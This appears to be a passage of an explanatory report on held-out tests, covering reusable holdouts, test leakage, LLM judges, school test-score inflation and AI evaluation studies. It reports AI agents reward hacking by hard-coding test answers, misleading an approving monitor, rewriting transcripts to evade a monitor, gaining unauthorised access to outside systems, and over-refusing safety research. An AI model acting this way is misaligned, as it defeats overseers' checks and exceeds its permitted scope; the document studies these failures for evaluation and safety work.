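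The Ladder does little harm to honest entrants. Blum and Hardt used it to rescore a real Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, and only a few of the top ten entries changed places. That contest had shown little overfitting, so it could not show how much the Ladder helps in practice.

### The reusable holdout

In Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' main method, the analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the held-out items only through a program. When the analyst wants to check an average, such as a model's accuracy, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training figure, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.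 The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that the analyst can't work out the exact held-out figure by finding where the program switches from one figure to the other.

The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that no single item has much influence on the answers. Replacing one held-out item with another can change the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of exp(ε), where ε is small. An analyst who can barely tell whether a given item is in the held-out set has little chance of fitting a model to it.

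In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of the number of items. But the constants are large. For 95% confidence that every answer is within 10 points of the truth, over 1,000 queries with a budget of 10, the formulas in the proof require about 17 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those settings for practical use, and their experiment used looser ones.

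In the experiment, the training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples, and every example had 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst looked for features that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary held-out set was over 63%, though no classifier could do better than 50% because the labels were random. With Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared, and the reported accuracy was wrong by no more than about four points.

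The researchers then made 20 of the features slightly informative, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. Even the best possible classifier would have been only about 61% accurate on that data, so the spurious result from the first data set looked better than any real result from the second could have.

### New test sets for image classifiers

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined what had gone wrong in practice after researchers had compared image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. The team built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as it could, and ran existing classifiers on them.

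Accuracy fell significantly, but the classifiers ranked in almost exactly the same order as before, and each extra point of accuracy on an old test set corresponded to more than one extra point on the new one. If years of overfitting to the old test items had caused the drop, recent gains should have shrunk on new items. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated use of the old ones had done little harm.

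Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason reuse sometimes does so little damage. Researchers who use a test only to see whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore small differences, are in effect following the Ladder. Similarity between the competing models probably helps too. In the Kaggle contest, the best entries tended to fail on the same items, so a lucky or unlucky choice of items moved all their scores together and barely changed their ranking.

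That is more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for someone deciding whether one model is good enough. A developer who releases any model that scores above 90% needs that score to hold on new items, and the image classifiers' scores did not. The image tests also measured what the researchers wanted, which was image recognition. When a test procedure measures the wrong thing, new items from the same procedure can't reveal the problem, although they can reveal that a model fits the old items.

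### Test items in the training data

Language models can also be trained on the test items themselves, or close descriptions of them, because their training data include a large part of the public internet, where the items may appear. This leakage differs from reuse, which passes on information about a test a few bits at a time through people's decisions.

Leakage can change a ranking. Suppose model A passes 60% of items it has never seen and model B passes 55%. If a fifth of the test items were in B's training data and B passes all of those, B scores 64% and ranks above A. A larger test doesn't help if the same share of it has leaked.

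Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the precautions the company took with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic was concerned that a model could learn to do well on an alignment evaluation in a narrow way, so that the result no longer reflects how it behaves in similar situations. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting". Training on the evaluation would cause it, and so could repeatedly adjusting the training until the result improves.

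Anthropic searched for canary strings to keep public test sets out of the training data. These are unique sequences of characters that test designers put in their files for this purpose. The search finds only text that contains these strings, so it usually misses paraphrases of test items and articles about the test. Anthropic also built no copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training.

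Anthropic's policy is not to train on judgments of the chain of thought, but a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes were mainly in computer-use and office tasks, with a few in science and mathematics. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but finds it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning.

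The training of older models also influenced Mythos Preview, though less directly. Early in its own training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of those earlier models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Training pressure on one model can therefore affect its successors long after the developer stops applying it.

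### Using a test's results without training on it

A developer can't ignore what a held-out test finds, so Anthropic tries to limit how much of the test reaches the model by using three separate sets of material. Monitoring and audits form the outer test, and nobody trains on them or repeatedly adjusts a model to satisfy them. When they reveal a problem, the developers build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it and test fixes on that evaluation. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the outer test nor the small evaluation.

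One Anthropic model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance in other training data, where certain stylistic features had become associated with refusal, and corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Fixing models that resorted to blackmail took several months. Anthropic left some problems unfixed, including one involving whistleblowing, because it had not done enough work to understand their causes. Avoiding training on a test can therefore mean releasing a model with a known fault.

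Anthropic also measured how much a monitor's feedback helps a model evade it. The company took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. When the model had only one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every kind of cheating still set off a severe alert. The model then got up to ten rounds, with five versions in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the kinds of cheating then fell below the threshold for a severe alert. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against the monitor. The result still illustrates how much value a monitor loses when a developer keeps adjusting a model in response to its results.

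Anthropic concludes that the risk of Goodharting in its alignment evaluations was low. The company was assessing its own procedures, though its disclosure of the 8% error is some evidence of candour. Even an uncontaminated test can miss problems. The evaluations did not find the most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview, which came to light when staff used the model for complicated work.

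### Held-out judges that share the model's errors

Even a secret test with new items needs a judge, which is often another language model. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the one that was.

Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, drew criticism in 2026 for relying on similar judges. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised the training transcripts that reviewers checked for worrying behaviour, and also graded Opus 4.8 on how well it followed Anthropic's written principles. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 ran an automated audit of about 2,600 sessions. If their shared training left Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with the same blind spot, Opus 4.7 would probably miss the resulting faults in Opus 4.8.

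Anthropic acknowledges in the system card, the document it publishes with each new model, that the marks may reflect the judge's biases. Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's and found no large effect. This check would not detect a judge that is impartial about the label but makes the same mistakes as the model it is marking.

The criticism doesn't show that the favourable verdict on Opus 4.8 was wrong. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, also ran some tests. Based on Kohli's panel, using another company's model as the judge might not have helped much either.

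### Held-out judges that disagree

Judges can also differ so much that a developer doesn't know which to trust. Afrin and Shihab had two held-out reward models, one built on Llama-3-8B and the other on Mistral-7B, each rank eight answers from a small language model to every prompt. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

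On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.42. About 37% of all the answers were correct. When at least one of the eight answers was correct, the two judges ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. The panel they were supposed to check did so 62% of the time, so the judges used as the standard were only a little more accurate than the panel.

On open-ended prompts, which have no answer key, the correlation was −0.21. Two judges that both follow true quality, with errors that are independent of each other and of quality, should correlate positively. A negative correlation means that at least one of them is a poor guide to quality on those prompts, or that their errors are negatively correlated. The audit's result also depended on the judge. On these prompts, the average quality lost by not picking the best answer was 4.0 according to one judge and 7.3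 according to the other.

A developer with one held-out judge would have seen only one of those figures and had no reason to doubt it. Disagreement between two held-out judges is at least a warning, but agreement is harder to interpret. If the two judges on GSM8K were equally accurate and had independent errors, a correlation of 0.42 between them would mean that each had a correlation of about 0.65 with true quality. If they shared errors, their correlation with true quality would be lower.

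A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish evaluations from real use, the model was right 79% of the time.

### Protecting a test

The simplest protection against repeated use is a budget. The developer decides in advance how many times to consult the test, records every use, and asks for no more detail than the decision requires. The developer can also borrow an idea from Thresholdout, whose guarantee doesn't require the estimate it checks against the held-out data to come from a training set. The developer can therefore predict the test score and see the actual score only if the prediction is off by more than a few points, so that a correct prediction reveals very little about the test.

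Using fresh items for each decision is safer but reduces precision. Ten separate sets of 400 items give ten independent estimates, each with a standard error of up to 2.5 points, whereas a single set of 4,000 has a standard error of up to 0.8. Kaggle compromises by letting teams check their scores on one part of the test throughout the contest and keeping the other part for the end.

Fresh items also help to detect leakage if someone writes them after the developer has collected the training data. A lower score on the new items doesn't prove that the old ones had leaked, because the new items may be harder, as with the new ImageNet images. Comparing the model with one that can't have seen the old items helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose model A, which hasn't seen the old items, falls from 60% to 57% on the new ones, while model B falls from 64% to 52%. If the new items are equally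 hard for both models, difficulty explains three of the twelve points that B lost, and leakage probably explains the other nine.

Keeping to a budget and keeping items out of the training data are easier when the people who hold the test aren't the people who build the model. Competition hosts already work this way. An AI developer could give the items to a separate team or an outside institute, which would run the test and return only the agreed answer. The test holders would also need some say over what the training code can read, since Anthropic's error exposed the chain of thought without anyone handing over a test. However, a developer who hears only that a model failed doesn't know what to fix. A small separate evaluation like Anthropic's can help, but somebody has to reveal enough about the failure to build it.

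None of these measures corrects a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model. Correcting those mistakes takes a different kind of evidence, such as a program that checks answers, people who mark a sample by hand, or records of how the model behaves in real work. A judge that reads only transcripts also cannot find reasoning that the model never wrote down. For Opus 4.8, the review of training transcripts found the model speculating about how to satisfy a grader, in ways that departed from the purpose of the task, in about 0.1% of episodes. A preliminary study of the model's internal activity found signs that it was adapting to a grader in about 0.5%, but this figure is uncertain because it depends on how the researchers prompted their tool and includes some cases that Anthropic considers harmless.

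## What held-out tests have revealed in schools, code and alignment research

In the 1980s, many American states and school districts began to hold teachers and schools accountable for their pupils' test scores. Scores often rose in the first few years, and people disagreed about whether pupils were learning more or only getting better at one particular test. A second test that nobody had prepared them for could help distinguish the two.

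### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils, aged about eight or nine, in 36 schools.

The scores are grade equivalents, which express performance as a school year and month. An average third-grade pupil would score 3.7 in spring, when the district held its tests. The next table shows the median school's score in mathematics.

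| Year | Old test | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 4.25 | not in use |
| 1987 | not in use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 | 4.3 |

The district's published scores fell when the new test came in and had fully recovered by 1990. But on the old test, the schools scored about four months lower than in 1986. The 1990 figures understate the difference between the tests, because the old test's norms were older and easier. On comparable norms, the old-test score was 3.7, six months below the new-test score.

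In reading, the median school gained only one month on the new test after 1987, so there was little improvement to question. By 1990 the school did about equally well on both tests.

Pupils may try less hard on a test that has no consequences. To check this, the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions but the same design. These pupils scored within a month of their results on the district's own test, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap in mathematics. They probably hadn't just memorised particular questions either. It seems more likely that teachers had concentrated on the new test's style and choice of topics, which would help pupils on any form of that test.

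Another group took a test that the researchers had written to cover the same content in different ways, for example with open-ended questions. Open-ended questions are harder, so the researchers calibrated the scores on pupils in two other districts, where schools were under no pressure to do well on the new test. After this correction, the pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the district's test.

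*Source of Lake Wobegon* criticizes this research for not identifying the district or the tests. This is a real weakness, because nobody else can repeat the comparison or check what the tests covered. The researchers had promised confidentiality to get any district to take part, but one of their main sites still withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk. The results are also preliminary and cover only one grade.

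### The "Texas miracle"

In 1994, Texas made a statewide test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), the centre of its school system. Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The state published the questions each year and wrote very similar ones for the next year's test. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

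In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2000) compared these gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils. NAEP results have no consequences for pupils or teachers, so schools have little reason to prepare pupils for the test. The researchers measured gains on both tests in standard deviations, which puts them on one scale.

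Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as the national improvement. Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception, with NAEP scores rising by 0.25 to 0.43, well above the national trend, though TAAS scores still rose much more.

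The tests also gave conflicting results on whether black and Hispanic pupils were catching up with white pupils. State officials said they were, and the gaps did shrink considerably on the TAAS, but they grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP. Klein and colleagues point out that some pupils were already getting nearly full marks on the TAAS, which could narrow the gap artificially. But that ceiling would also have held down the TAAS gains, so it can't explain why they were so much larger than the gains on NAEP.

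### Did the two Texas tests measure the same skills?

A gap between two tests shows inflation only if both are meant to measure the same thing. The TAAS followed the state's curriculum, while NAEP followed a national panel's view of what pupils should know. If Texas schools taught their own curriculum well, some of the extra gain could be real learning that NAEP didn't test. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the tests in detail. They quote Robert Linn, a testing expert, who warned that "Divergence of trends does not prove that NAEP is right", but they doubt that reading and mathematics in Texas could differ so much from the same subjects elsewhere.

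That reply is reasonable for reading, which is much the same skill everywhere, but less convincing for mathematics, where the choice of topics matters more. The 1991 study is less open to the objection because one of its tests was written to match the content of the district's own test.

Klein and colleagues also had data from about 2,000 fifth-grade pupils in 20 Texas schools, who took three other tests a few weeks after the TAAS. Pupils who did well on the TAAS tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. For schools' average scores, the correlations between the TAAS and the other tests were only −0.07 to 0.21, while the other three tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. A school's TAAS average, which the state used to judge it, was therefore almost useless for predicting its averages on the other tests. The schools were not representative of Texas, and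 20 is a small number, but correlations near zero would be unlikely if the true values were 0.7 or more.

City Journal's *The Texas School Miracle Is for Real* defends the state's record by citing a rise in the share of pupils passing the graduation exam, from 53% in 1994 to 78% in 1998. That exam is part of the TAAS, so its pass rate can't show whether TAAS gains reflected wider learning. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that the new findings seemed to contradict an earlier RAND study that had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. The two findings can both be true, because Texas may have done better on NAEP than other states with similar pupils while the TAAS exaggerated how much its pupils had improved.

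### Hidden tests for computer code

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare its output with the correct one. An AI agent that can read the tests may be able to pass them without solving the problem, for instance by listing the expected answers in its code. This is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing the task.

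*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. It hid a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and left the rest where the agents could read them. It tested three commercial agents with models from 2025: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Of the 462 solutions, 14 passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. People who read the code judged that seven of these were reward hacking and three were shortcuts that worked for only some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a rare case. Five of the seven hacks came from nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, so copying the expected output was sometimes the only practical way to pass.

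The next table covers Claude Code's solutions to the 145 problems without this flaw, with the published percentages converted to numbers.

| Kind of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Shortcut for some inputs | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Reward hacking | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Seventy solutions pass the visible tests, but seven of them don't properly solve the problem. The hidden tests reject four of those seven, along with two honest attempts. The other three are shortcuts that pass every test because the contest's test cases are badly distributed.

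Suppose a program handles small inputs correctly but always returns 0 for large ones. If 0 happens to be correct for every large input in the test set, the program passes. Hiding a random 30% of that set doesn't help catch the error, because 0 is also correct for every large input in the hidden portion.

A language model judge that reads the code can detect a fixed answer whatever the tests contain. Gabor and colleagues tested several such judges on solutions from Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5 found 10 of the 12 human-confirmed cases and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 solutions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, and most of the other errors were debatable. The researchers concluded that judges were much more useful than hidden tests here, though hidden tests are cheaper and could serve as a first filter.

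The results probably overstate the judges' accuracy a little. People closely reviewed only 27 solutions, mostly ones that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, and spot-checked some of the rest. A trick that passed every check could easily have gone uncounted. Nobody had trained the agents to satisfy these judges, and Wong and colleagues found that such training makes judges much less accurate. Short contest programs are also easier to judge than large pieces of software.

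Gabor and colleagues later tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using GPT-5 as the only judge and dropping the hidden tests. Their results make that choice understandable, but it removed an easy check on the judge.

### Automated researchers with one score to improve

AI agents can also do the optimising, by inventing and testing ways to train other models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how to use a weak model to teach a stronger one. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for the one people may face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

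The agents' score was the share of a performance gap they recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could with ideal training. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 on the same chat tasks after five more days.

Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents had not optimised for. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the strong model worse at code. When Anthropic used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

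The fall from 0.97 to 0.47 shows that the chat score was a poor guide to results on code. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from overfitting, since code may be harder for any such method. Anthropic thinks the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with, and suggests letting them test their ideas on several kinds of task during the research. It also cautions that the production trial covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

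### Automated researchers with several scores to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner roughly followed this advice in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 three to five benchmarks for each of ten alignment failures. The benchmarks for each failure differ in source and approach. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguise a harmful request with a string of odd characters, a role-play or a rewording.

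Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour, and receive the scores. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks got zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

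The next table shows the best result for each failure. The researchers later tried one of the leading methods on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the one the agents had used.

| Failure | Gap closed | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2 times |
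| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. If the methods had done nothing, the chance of ten improvements out of ten would have been about 1 in 1,000. This is good evidence that some improvement carried over to the unseen benchmarks, but even a small gain over the untrained model counts as a success. A method could close 82% of the gap on the benchmarks it was chosen for and only 5% on the unseen one, and still pass.

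The researchers then used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a held-out test of that choice. They kept Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations, as the held-out test. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The improvements on the unseen benchmarks also held up on the larger models.

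Chen and colleagues repeated part of the work with only one benchmark to optimise, and the result did not generalise. That comparison is better evidence of the value of using several proxies than the contrast with the April study, because the two studies also used different tasks and versions of Claude.

### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

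The contest was uneven because the agents saw their scores and could try again about 150 times per failure, while the humans submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. The optimiser's curse also inflates the best score more when there are more attempts. Among equally good methods, noise alone would make the best of 150 scores about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about 1.0 for the best of four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and see the result as a case for letting agents find promising methods that people then refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

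The agents sometimes exploited the noise deliberately. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved each method. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its result. The monitor and the model that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have shared blind spots.

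In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 60 hours' work, but the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was not a held-out test. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence than the improvements on Petri in the main study.

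Chen and colleagues list several other limits. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured, and the human participants may not have been the strongest in the field. The approach also needs a benchmark for each failure, and some failures are too new or too rare to have one.

### Misalignment that the tests did not reveal

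In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the assessment, the company had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier audits had found milder forms of both, but none had included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

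Anthropic has since added tests of these conditions. In one, a misconfigured exercise can only be solved by going outside its scope. In others, a model can't finish its task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The company is also extending its audits to sessions with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

In the misconfigured exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before acting, the newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true, so it's unclear what they would do in a real one.

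Another new test measures biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the two newer models about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely, so it could not have repeatedly adjusted its training to improve the score. That makes the improvement more convincing than one on a familiar test. But Anthropic built the test from scenarios that had already drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models, which may make models that weren't used to choose the scenarios look better by comparison.

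The earlier tests may have detected a small part of the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task had a legitimate obstacle. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the usual variation between training runs, but a difference that small can still be real when a test is noisy. Anthropic released that version, which staff found much easier to use, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

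A monitor meant to catch dangerous behaviour in completed work would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic ran it on the record of the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed, which shows that including a model's own justifications can make a monitor less effective.

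### What a gap proves, and what its absence proves

The results of held-out tests depend heavily on the measure chosen. In the district that changed its test, pupils did as well on a parallel form of the new test as on the new test itself, so that comparison showed no problem. But the old test and the one with open-ended questions both showed a large gap in mathematics. Hiding a random share of the unit tests in *EvilGenie* was similar to using a parallel form, and it missed solutions that a reader of the code could identify.

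A gap is usually stronger evidence than the lack of one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some fault, and that a test wrongly flags 5% of models without it. The test flags 90% of models with the fault if it covers the situations in which the fault appears, but only 5% if it doesn't, the same rate as for models without the fault.

| Chance that the test covers the fault | Chance of the fault if the test flags the model | Chance of the fault if it doesn't |
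| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 48% |

When coverage is poor, a flag still raises the chance of a fault considerably, but a pass barely lowers it from 50%. For this kind of exercise, Anthropic's audits before the incidents matched the bottom row. The August study's unseen benchmarks and Petri audits give more reassurance, but only about the ten failures they were designed to detect. A pass is even less informative when tests are reused or leaked.

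The table assumes that false alarms are rare, which isn't always true. Four of the 14 gaps in *EvilGenie* came from honest attempts, part of the Texas gap may reflect different curricula, and the gold judge in the Rubric Dropout experiments may have scored a new style of answer too low.

A held-out test that differs more from the optimised one can catch more kinds of fault, but a gap between their scores is then harder to interpret. Giving both tests to a group trained for neither can reduce this problem. Koretz and colleagues did something close to this when they calibrated their open-ended test in two other districts.
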